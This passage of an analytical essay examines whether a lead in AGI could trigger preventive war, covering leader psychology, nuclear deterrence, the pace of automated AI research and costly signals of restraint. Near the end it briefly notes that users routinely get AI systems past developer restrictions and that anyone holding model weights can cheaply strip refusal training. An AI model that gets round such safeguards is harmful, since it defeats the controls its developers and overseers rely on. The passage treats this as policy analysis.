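Whitlark's classification of leaders also depends on how she defines "considering" force. She counts leaders as having considered it only if they involved the national security bureaucracy and asked for feasibility studies. She therefore lists Truman as not having considered force against the Soviet programme, despite his private note about dropping a bomb on Stalin. She also lists George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria's reactor, although Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert had asked him to bomb it and his advisers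 had discussed the request.

### Renshon and the psychology of prevention

Renshon (2006), in *Why leaders choose war*, also takes the individual leader as the unit of study. He examined American planning for war from 1946 to 1954, Britain's part in the Suez war, Israel's 1981 raid, India's plans between 1982 and 2002, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Neither the American nor the Indian plans led to a preventive war, so he could compare leaders who attacked with leaders who held back.

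Renshon identifies six factors that push a leader towards preventive action:

- declining relative power
- a situation that favours striking first
- a belief that there is only a brief chance to act
- a belief that war is inevitable
- an image of the adversary as acting in bad faith
- black-and-white thinking

The first three factors are close to conditions in the bargaining models, and the other three describe how a leader interprets his situation. Eden, for instance, had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 over concessions to Mussolini, and in 1956 he compared Egypt's president, Nasser, with Mussolini and Hitler. Five cases are too few to establish how much each factor matters, but they can show which ones recur.

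In the model, a leader's beliefs about the adversary can change the decision. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent and war costs each side 1, and that B gets half of this year's benefit. War now is worth 4 to B. Waiting is worth 5 if B expects to bargain well next year, but only 3.2 if B is convinced that A will attack next year whatever happens, so in that case B fights now. Moltke, who believed in 1914 that war was coming anyway, reasoned in much this way. Two leaders could agree on the military balance and still choose differently because one trusted the other side slightly more.

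Psychologists have found errors in judgement that tend to favour the more suspicious leader. In an article summarized in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that leaders exaggerate an adversary's hostility, misjudge how the adversary sees them, expect too much once fighting starts and concede too little in negotiations. The third error is an information problem in Fearon's terms.

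New Books Network's *Why Nations Still Fight* describes a 2026 book in which Richard Ned Lebow argues, from data on wars and interventions since 1945, that states that start wars routinely lose. He blames miscalculation and arrogance, and thinks rationalist theories don't apply to war. Biased leaders could also produce this pattern, since Jackson and Morelli's model predicts that they will enter wars they are less likely to win. A count of defeats doesn't show whether a leader misjudged the odds or knew them and expected others to bear the losses.

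### Fear of loss

In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people make choices involving risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have now, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In one experiment, 80 per cent of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent preferred the gamble.

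A leader facing decline might choose the same way. If he would lose 30 by giving way and had an even chance of losing 65 or nothing by going to war, many people in his place would fight, although war is worse on average.

But fear of loss makes war more attractive mainly when victory would only preserve what the state already has. In the running example, B holds half the benefit, worth 5, and a war that costs 1 would leave it with 9 if it wins and −1 if it loses, an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6. If B's leader feels losses twice as strongly as gains, war feels like a loss of 4 on average. When A's chance of winning will rise to 60 per cent, the best peace is worth 3.7, a loss of 1.3 that feels like 2.6, so the leader keeps the peace even though Fearon's condition predicts war. When A's chance will rise to 80 per cent, peace feels like a loss of 6.2 and the leader fights.

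There are other reasons to be cautious about applying prospect theory to states. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects were individuals who knew the exact odds, whereas governments decide in groups and have to guess the odds. Researchers also rarely know a leader's reference point. Hitler may have compared Germany with what it had been in 1914 rather than with what it was at the time, and a scholar who chooses the reference point afterwards can make the theory fit almost any decision. The rising state's leaders may be subject to the same effect. If they already think of their future strength as theirs, the concessions that would keep the peace will feel like losses.

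### Forecasting with the same shift and different leaders

Even an analyst who knew exactly how power would shift could not tell whether war would follow. In the first example in this section, the outcome changes from peace to war when the leader's share of the cost falls below four fifths, and no outsider could measure that share precisely enough to predict the outcome.

Leadership turnover makes preventive war more likely because it gives the declining state more chances of getting a leader who will fight. Suppose a window for preventive war stays open for twenty years and one leader in ten would use it. If a single leader rules throughout, the chance of war is 10 per cent. If five leaders hold office in turn and their views are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 41 per cent. In practice a party or an army usually chooses successors who think alike, which lowers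 this figure.

Whitlark's method could narrow the range, because an analyst can study what a leader believed before the crisis begins. A fair test would have people judge leaders' beliefs from early records, without knowing what the leaders later did, and then compare those judgements with the leaders' actual decisions. The method would be hard to use on the leaders who matter most here. Historians can read Kennedy's student thesis and letters, but they have little private material on China's current leaders beyond what the Communist Party has chosen to publish.

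## Whether AGI would shift power far, fast and for long

China's leaders could fear an American AGI even without good reason. How justified their fear would be depends on how much power the leading country would gain, how quickly, and for how long. Writers on AGI often treat these as one question, but a country might gain a lot of power so slowly that its rival had time to adjust, or pull far ahead within months and lose the lead a year later.

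### The claim of a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a large shift. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would provide a decisive economic and military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, and that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

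*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals in any conflict that stayed below the nuclear level, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power grids. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel their nuclear deterrent, perhaps by finding their submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down whatever they fired back. The difference matters a great deal to a declining state. China might lose Taiwan if a rival had subnuclear dominance, but it would have no means of resisting any demand from a rival with a strategic monopoly.

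Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a policy research institute, list five hard security problems that AGI might create. One is the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons". Another is a broad change in the balance of power, which could happen without a new weapon if one country used AGI so much better than the others that it outgrew them.

Writers also differ on what a decisive advantage would involve. Patell and Guest, using Coates's definition, say a country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They report that Coates thinks AGI is unlikely to achieve this. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, uses a less demanding standard. He thinks a country with a decisive advantage could be almost certain of getting its way and still suffer heavy losses, for instance if a few Chinese warheads survived and hit American cities.

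*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on retaliation. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and $I$ the cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose a state loses 1 unit of value by acting and another 100 if its strike fails. To justify acting, the prize must be worth about 2 units if the strike is 99 per cent sure to work, 12 if it is 90 per cent sure, and 102 if the odds are even. The paper then assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates its rivals completely, so that they can't strike back. Under that assumption, waiting protects nobody, and the race is much harder to restrain than the nuclear standoff was. This conclusion holds only if AGI does remove the threat of retaliation.

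### Why nuclear retaliation might survive

In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not shift power far, fast and for long. Before nuclear weapons, a state could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle, so it no longer needs a large economy to survive. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would be no easier to invade if AGI made the United States much richer.

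To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. An AGI could simulate the strike, but it would have no test data to show whether the simulations were accurate. Even small failures would matter, because a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads would leave about 30.

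Fearon adds that a defender can make itself unpredictable. An AGI could not predict a general's line of attack if he chose it by tossing coins in private, and a hypersonic missile can change course at random. Defenders can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the attacker's cities, hiding them on the seabed, or using long-range torpedoes such as Russia's Poseidon. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggested to him that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

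These answers work only if the defender has time to act on them. Fearon expects that it would, because even a brilliant weapon design must be funded and built, which takes thousands of small decisions in organizations whose members disagree. He makes an exception for AGI that could control people's minds. He also concedes that AGI might improve a first strike's odds of success against today's forces, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberattack could greatly help conventional operations in the short run. A country with such an advantage might take territory that its nuclear-armed rival did not consider vital.

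His argument is strongest about leaders' confidence. A leader who can't estimate the odds that a disarming strike would succeed will probably not order one, even if it would have worked. The argument is weaker about what AGI could do. He derives limits from physics, randomness, missing information and the difficulty of coordinating many people, but concedes that these limits are not at all tight.

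#### Geist's argument from computation

Edward Geist, whose 2023 book Fearon cites with approval, goes further and argues that no computer could reliably lift the fog of war. Lin (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons. First, some sensor reports may be false, and the data can't supply the theory an analyst needs to know which ones to ignore. Second, combining the reports becomes harder as they accumulate. If each of 50 radar contacts might be either a missile launcher or a decoy, there are about a thousand trillion possible pictures of the battlefield. Ten more contacts multiply that number by about a thousand.

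Lin admires the book but points out two gaps in this part of it. The result from computer science applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. Approximate answers can also take far less computation than exact ones. Easier problems and approximate answers probably help a commander on an ordinary battlefield more than one planning a first strike, who can't settle for finding most of the launchers unless he has some way of dealing with the rest.

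Geist also expects the hider to use AI. The techniques that might find a submarine would also be the best way to hide one. A state can test decoys against its own sensors, while its enemy has to guess what the decoys look like. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked signals, doctored images and objects built to confuse an enemy's AI.

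#### The reply from cost

The most developed answer to Fearon and Geist is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach because the equipment is too expensive, not because physics forbids them. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defence loses any arms race. Pimpale thinks the price of military hardware could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, but only for the country with the better AI.

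That country could then build several enormous systems at once. Radar satellites might detect the surface wakes of moving submarines and track mobile launchers. Laser satellites might find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop missiles that survived a first strike. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale stresses that missile defence lets an attacker tolerate an imperfect strike, so even an approximate search can be useful. More precise missiles with smaller warheads might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which he fears could make a first strike politically thinkable.

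His own figures give some reason for doubt. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration, law and sales. If AI did all of that for nothing, the companies would still have to pay to make and launch rockets, which accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of the total, so their costs would fall to a half or a third. For a tenfold cut, they would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of what remained. That is possible, because part of it is office work and bought components include their makers' research costs, but it is a much stronger assumption. In his example, the interceptor's cost also has to fall from $10 million to $100,000 to win the race, and a tenfold cut would only bring it level with the missile's.

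Satellites help his case more than interceptors do. An attacker needs more interceptors for each missile its rival adds, but a radar constellation that covers the whole Earth can search for extra launchers at little extra cost. The rival would have to answer with decoys, and nobody has shown publicly how well cheap decoys would work against an AI trained to spot them.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay for readers who take superintelligence seriously, puts the likely outcome between these views. Nuclear weapons would give a state time, and the outcome would depend on whether the state could use it. China, with its own AI industry, could probably keep repairing its deterrent faster than the United States could undermine it. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might decline until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union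 did. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm or coerce.

### How fast software could become military power

The argument for a sudden shift depends on AI being able to do AI research. Developing a model is largely a matter of writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. If a model could do this work as well as the people who built it, a company could run thousands of copies to help build a better model, which would then do the research better still. Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. A country that reached this stage a few months before its rival might be far ahead by the time the rival got there.

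Anthropic, a leading American developer, reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from Anthropic's own index, and its own models made the ratings, so they need an outside check. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

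Automating much of the work might have little effect on the pace because the rest still takes time. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and nine tenths to make it ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out experiments that people would never have had time to try, which would raise the pace, and the limited supply of chips to run them on, which would lower it. If it is roughly right, most of the acceleration would come when AI was doing nearly all the work, and a modest speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later.

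Most military power also needs hardware, which can take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The Trump administration has allowed three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls even that generous. The same essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of stopping a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile, because it could not know where the missile would be launched. Pimpale's forecast runs to the mid-2030s, although it assumes that AI will do most of the engineering.

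Slow construction can work against the defender as well as for it. A state that discovers a flaw in its submarines may need a decade to replace them, while its rival uses AI to look for the next flaw. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the possibility that no government could keep ahead of new threats if replacement takes that long.

Software weapons could arrive much sooner, because a developer can copy a hacking program as soon as it works. A cyberweapon like the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe might go from idea to use in months. In his chapter, Fearon argues that an attack that shut down a rival's nuclear communications would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly by bombing the rival or overthrowing its government.

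The hardware may take years to build and still shift the balance abruptly at the end, because a disarming strike works only if every part of it works. Suppose an attacker has to find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, hit the silos and delay the order to retaliate. If it has an independent 80 per cent chance of success at each task, the whole strike works 41 per cent of the time. That rises to 81 per cent if the chance at each task is 95 per cent, and to 96 per cent if it is 99 per cent. A rival that watched the satellites go up for eight years might see its deterrent hold for most of that time and then fail within one or two. The speed matters because, in the running example, the same rise in A's chance of winning caused war when it came all at once but not when it came gradually.

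### Whether the follower catches up

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only published models, so the true lag is longer if American companies keep their strongest systems to themselves. Chinese developers also learn from publicly available American models, which they could not do if those models were kept secret.

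The same lag can matter more when technology advances faster. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a century of discovery happens in a decade, with advances that might include radar, stealth aircraft, satellite reconnaissance and the atomic bomb. If technology moved ten times as fast as now, a follower seven months behind would lack what currently takes nearly six years to develop. It is far from clear that a six-year lead would be enough for dominance, since the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and could not dictate Soviet policy.

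An early lead could grow and then disappear. In a simple example, two countries are seven months apart when the leader automates its research and begins to move four times as fast. The follower does the same seven months later, by which time the leader has made 28 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap stays at 28 months' worth while both keep to the new speed. The follower closes the gap if the leader runs out of easy improvements or chips, but the gap keeps widening if the pace rises with every improvement. The dispute over whether a lead would last is largely about when the returns to automated research start to diminish, which nobody has measured at the relevant level of ability.

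Delaney also suggests that a follower might stay close if progress is slow enough or if it can keep stealing the leader's models. But stolen models still need computers to run on, and China has fewer advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how many chips a country has as well as on the quality of its AI, since more chips can run more digital workers. A country with the same model as its rival but far fewer chips might therefore get only a fraction of the work out of it.

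Delaney thinks a country far enough ahead could also interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built up its economy and armed forces. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect a decisive advantage think that beyond some point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely or even extend it. Patell and Guest note that rivals might instead expect to catch up or gain some other advantage. A promise of restraint would then need to hold only until that happened.

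### Three shifts in the bargaining model

The earlier examples can show what these possibilities mean for war. As before, the whole benefit is worth 10, A would have an even chance of winning a war today, and each year counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. This time each side would lose 2 by fighting, a fifth of the whole benefit, whoever wins.

| What happens to A's chance of winning | Best peace A can offer B | War now for B | Result |
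|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 80% next year and stays there | 1.00 | 3 | War |
| Rises to 80% for three years, then returns to 50% | 2.97 | 3 | War, just |
| Rises to 80% for two years, then returns to 50% | 3.19 | 3 | Peace |
| Stays at 50% while A grows richer | 3.70 | 3 | Peace |

A takes the whole benefit while it is ahead, because fighting at those odds is worth nothing to B. If the lead is permanent, B gets only what A gives it in the first year. If B will recover in two years, it can endure the bad years and still do better than by fighting.

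A leader in AGI with a short lead also becomes the declining state and may attack before its rival catches up, a danger that Bas and Coe described. If war costs each side only 1, A can expect 7 from attacking in the last year of its lead, but no more than 6.4 from keeping the peace, even if it takes everything that year. So A would attack, and B, foreseeing this, attacks first. The danger disappears if the follower catches up gradually. When A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 50 per cent at five points a year, A does better by keeping the peace throughout.

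The last row describes a country that grows much richer through AGI but still can't escape nuclear retaliation. Its wealth would not improve its odds in a war that threatened its rival's survival, so the rival would gain nothing by attacking. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher who discussed the question with 80,000 Hours, thinks fear of nuclear retaliation would still restrain states in such a world. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of the United States, which is 15 times as rich as Russia but still can't make it obey.

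A's economic growth could still hurt B. A can make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a richer country might do this to a poorer one for years. But A can't know which demand would go too far. B's losses would grow slowly, as in Krainin's model, and a patient government might be tempted to resist early. But it would probably resist over a particular demand, since attacking A would not undo A's growth.

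All four rows assume that war costs fairly little. Between two countries that can destroy each other's cities, war would cost more than the disputed benefit, and B would not fight to protect its share in any of the four cases. In the earlier example, where war cost 20, fighting made sense for B only if it expected surrender to bring a further loss of about 36, more than three times the value of everything in dispute. Only a shift that threatened B's existence could bring such a loss, so the shift most likely to justify a war between nuclear powers is a strategic monopoly, which Fearon considers the least likely result of AGI.

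### What would distinguish the cases

Scores on AI tests would rise in all three cases, and the share of research that AI leads probably would too. The pace of progress is a better indicator, especially when combined with the lag between countries. If research sped up several times over and stayed that fast while the follower remained months behind, the gap in what the two countries could build would be growing. If the follower's lag shrank, or the pace levelled off soon after automation, any advantage would probably be temporary.

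The prices of satellites and rockets would test Pimpale's argument well before the mid-2030s. If AI designs most new ones and they still cost about as much as now, the cheap interceptors are not coming. A price fall of two thirds would fit the companies' accounts, and missile defence would still be a losing race in his example. A fall of nine tenths in the leading country alone would be cause for alarm. A working shield would also be hard to hide, because it would need tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and other governments could count the launches. A country that grew very rich without building these systems would match the last row of the table.

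The most useful evidence would be a test of whether an AI could find submarines and mobile launchers whose crews were hiding and using decoys. A government could run this test against its own forces in an exercise. It would have strong reason to keep the result secret, so a rival might count all the government's satellites and still not know whether they could detect the rival's submarines.

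## Whether the state that leads in AGI could promise restraint

A government that can't tell whether its submarines are safe might still feel secure if it trusted its rival never to attack them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could earn that trust before it gained a decisive advantage from AI. They have in mind a narrow promise that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could still grow rich and drive harder bargains over trade or territory, so the promise would not remove the fear at the centre of Fearon's theory, that the stronger state will demand more. But the promise does address threats to a state's existence, which are the shifts most likely to justify a war between nuclear powers.

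States often do not need promises of restraint. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* finds that threats are useful in most negotiations, but assurances are necessary only if war would otherwise follow, for instance because power is shifting. According to *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, the Soviet Union did not need to rely on American assurances during the Cold War, because any American attack would have brought catastrophic retaliation. If AGI made a rival's nuclear deterrent ineffective, the rival would have little to rely on except the leading state's assurances.

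### Why the breakthrough weakens the promise

Patell and Guest see two obstacles. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that AGI could make the penalty for breaking the promise too small to deter the leading state. Suppose the United States deposited a trillion dollars abroad and agreed to forfeit it if it attacked China. The deposit would equal about twelve days of American economic output today. If AGI made the economy ten times as large, the deposit would equal little more than one day's output, while the gain from dominating China might have grown enormously.

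The other is the type shift problem, which is that the state's aims may change after it makes the promise. A new president may be more aggressive than the one who made it, or the same president may want more as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held this kind of power, so a record of moderation under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to how one would use it. Patell and Guest think a rival may assume the worst.

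### Four ways to pay for a promise

A promise is easier to believe when making it requires something an insincere state would be unwilling to do. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make their signals costly. They can sink costs, for example by spending money on mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished four types of costly signal by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

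| Signal | When A pays | If A keeps its promise | If A breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | The money is gone | The money is gone |
| Instalment cost | Later | A pays | A pays |
| Tied hands | Later | A pays nothing | A pays |
| Reducible cost | Now | A gets some or all of it back | A loses it |

Fearon and Quek focused mainly on threats to fight. Patell and Guest use a simple game to apply the same four signals to a promise not to fight. The leading state, A, may be restrained or aggressive, and the other state, B, does not know which. A makes its promise and gives up whatever the signal requires. B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

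#### Sunk costs and instalments

Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a state that cares a lot about the dispute will sacrifice more to prove it. With a promise of restraint, an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one does. Suppose a preventive war would leave each side 10 worse off, and A would gain 50 from dominating B if it is aggressive but nothing if it is restrained. A restrained A would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would sacrifice up to 60, because peace spares it the war and also gives it the chance to dominate B later.

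If A spends 9 to show good faith, B learns nothing, since an aggressive A would have spent it too. If A spends 40, B should conclude that A is aggressive. There is no amount that only a restrained state would spend. Patell and Guest prove that this holds even if an aggressive A also fears that B will catch up.

Instalment costs have the same weakness. In Quek's example, a country that builds a nuclear base abroad sinks the cost of construction and then pays instalments to run it. An aggressive A would agree to thirty years of payments if it expected to dominate B in five. Quek adds that some instalments are promises, because a state can stop paying. The money A would save by stopping gives it a small extra reason to break its word.

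#### Tied hands

Tying hands can work only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the example, a penalty of 30 would leave an aggressive A ahead by 20, so it would make the promise, wait and break it. With a penalty of 50 or more, both kinds of A would make the promise and keep it, so B would not need to know which kind it faced.

A state that breaks a promise usually loses reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be nearly large enough to deter the state that leads in AGI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Other governments' disapproval would also matter less to a dominant state. The United States would still lose something, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have led the world by growing richer and inventing more,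 but Patell and Guest don't think this would be enough by itself.

The research on reputation is more encouraging, but it concerns smaller stakes, so it is weak evidence about a state able to disarm its rival. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint. They asked survey respondents whether China would go on contesting the American military presence after the United States accepted a Chinese demand. Greater Chinese power made the assurance less credible (a coefficient of −0.18), and a reputation for restraint made it more credible by nearly twice as much (0.34). Being a democracy may not help much, since *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* found that Americans expected a dictator to face about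 as much domestic punishment as an elected leader for backing down from a threat.

How convincing a signal is also depends on who receives it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested members of the Israeli parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both made threats more convincing, but that how convincing depended on each member's outlook on foreign policy. An American gesture might therefore reassure some Chinese leaders but not others.

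#### Reducible costs

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a programme of bomb shelters, which costs money now but reduces the losses in a war, so building them makes a government's threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest apply the same idea to a promise of restraint. A pays now and recovers the money only if it does not exploit its advantage. As with tied hands, this works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Unlike with tied hands, the penalty hurts A even if nobody is angry with it, because A has already handed over the money.

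Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Sunk costs, instalments and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This is a reason to take reducible costs seriously, though the respondents had nothing at stake and were judging a threat to fight rather than a promise of restraint.

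### The 10 per cent limit and what it assumes

Patell and Guest also work out how much risk of a change of heart B can tolerate. Suppose A is restrained when it makes the promise, but there is a chance $p$ that it will have turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. If B waits, it expects to lose $p$ times $V_B$, its loss from being dominated. If B attacks, it pays $c$, the cost of war. So B holds back only if

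$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

With a war cost of 10 and a loss of 100, B holds back only if the chance is at most 10 per cent.

This seems to conflict with the result for tied hands. If the penalty is 50 and an aggressive A would gain 50, the penalty deters any such A, including one that turned aggressive after making the promise. B would then have nothing to fear from a change of government, and $p$ would not matter. The formula gives a different answer because it omits the penalty and assumes that an A that turns aggressive always dominates B.

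That assumption is right, for example, when the new leader wants domination more than anyone expected when the two sides set the penalty. A penalty of 50 will not stop a president who values domination at 80. Patell and Guest seem to have this in mind when they write that the cost of a signal may no longer bind when the advantage arrives.

The other is less obvious and comes from a variant of their game. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B might build its own AGI if A leaves its advantage unused. Count this fear as a loss of 30, and let the penalty for breaking a promise be 65. If an aggressive A promised restraint, it would later get 50 − 65 = −15 by breaking the promise or −30 by keeping it. Both are worse than the −10 it gets from war now, so it refuses to promise. Only a restrained A promises, so B can safely believe the promise.

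But if that restrained A later turns aggressive, the early war is no longer an option. A now gets −15 from breaking its promise and −30 from keeping it, so it breaks the promise. The penalty was large enough to distinguish a restrained A from an aggressive one, but only a penalty of 80 or more would make A keep its promise after turning aggressive.

So B should ask how likely A is to gain from breaking the promise when the time comes. This chance rises if leaders become more aggressive, domination becomes more valuable or the penalty shrinks, and the power shift and type shift problems both contribute to it. On this reading, the penalty does not always have to match the largest possible gain. Suppose A's future leader has a 70 per cent chance of gaining nothing from domination, a 20 per cent chance of gaining 50 and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 200. Without a penalty, B faces a 30 per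 cent risk and attacks. A penalty of 50 cuts the risk to 10 per cent, which is just low enough for B to wait.

The limit also depends on the cost of war and the effectiveness of an attack, which the example holds fixed. If war would cost B 50 instead of 10, B could tolerate a 50 per cent risk. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping A's programme and did not change A's intentions, the limit would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If A's advantage outlasts several governments, the risk of a broken promise accumulates. With four presidents in turn, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of breaking the promise, the total risk is about 11.5 per cent, so B attacks because this exceeds the original 10 per cent limit.

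### Rules written into AI systems

Patell and Guest would combine many measures to reduce this risk, since they expect each to be inadequate alone. One measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. If the systems reliably followed such a rule, the United States could not use them to threaten another country's survival, whoever was president. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of breaking a promise instead of discouraging it.

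Nobody knows how to make an AI system follow its specification reliably. Users often get systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. The government could also easily remove the rule, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

The rule would also have to cover ordinary research. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still help design a better sensor, which the armed forces could use to find submarines. A rule broad enough to prevent this would block much useful science.

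The rule would also have to carry over to later generations of AI. If AI systems help build their successors, each one would have to refuse to build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and also dangerous. Developers may need to correct an AI whose goals have turned out badly, and a rule that survives every attempt to change it would get in the way. The same technique could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

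They think a weaker version would still be useful. A published rule that the government could change only through a public process would give B some warning and make a reversal embarrassing. They suggest that the government audit any removal of the rule and let as few people as possible use models without it.

#### What the rival would have to check

China would have to believe that the systems it knew about followed the rule and that no secret systems existed. Methods for checking known systems are still at an early stage, and close inspection might teach China how to build better ones. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the copies in use matched the versions they had tested.

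Ruling out secret systems is harder still. Training a powerful model takes large numbers of specialized chips, so inspectors could try to account for most of the chips in the United States. Patell and Guest also consider devices built into the chips that would enforce limits on what AI systems could do, but their designers think the devices might need several more years of work.

### Limits on the president's power to attack

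Another approach is to make it harder for one person to order an attack. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law, and the Trump administration said that it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

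Members of Congress introduced bills to strengthen the law in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It would not have covered a disarming strike by autonomous systems if the strike involved no soldiers in combat and lasted only an afternoon.

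Covert action is harder to control. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to eight senior members of Congress. The president can extend this limit after 180 days. Patell and Guest think most of Congress could stay uninformed indefinitely, and they suggest abolishing the extension or setting a firm deadline for disclosure.

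Suppose the president has a 20 per cent chance of turning aggressive, and an aggressive president would get approval from Congress half the time. Requiring that approval would cut the risk to B from 20 to 10 per cent, just inside the limit. But the requirement would reduce the risk by much less if Congress and the president turned aggressive for the same reason, as they might in a crisis over Taiwan.

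Patell and Guest also suggest tightening oversight of Special Access Programs, which the Pentagon uses for its most secret weapons, and appointing more officials with a record of caution to the jobs that control them. Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly changed its rules to cover weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that such weapons were close.

### Hostages and self-limiting weapons

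Patell and Guest describe three stronger measures and admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them at present.

#### Assets held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost, and in principle the two sides could make it as large as they needed.

But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait until the day after. A date some years after the breakthrough would at least give China time to develop its own AI. The amount is also a problem, since a sum that seems large today might be trivial to a country with AGI. Patell and Guest half-seriously suggest using historical treasures instead, which AGI would not make more plentiful.

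AI chips would be better collateral than money. The United States could put many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would not need a return date, because the United States would keep using them. They should also hold their value better than money after a breakthrough, since a country with AGI could put each chip to more use. However, the United States would have to send abroad a large share of the chips that give it its advantage. It might also recover them by force, though it would have to strike the host and China at the same time, before the host could react.

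#### Weapons built only for defence

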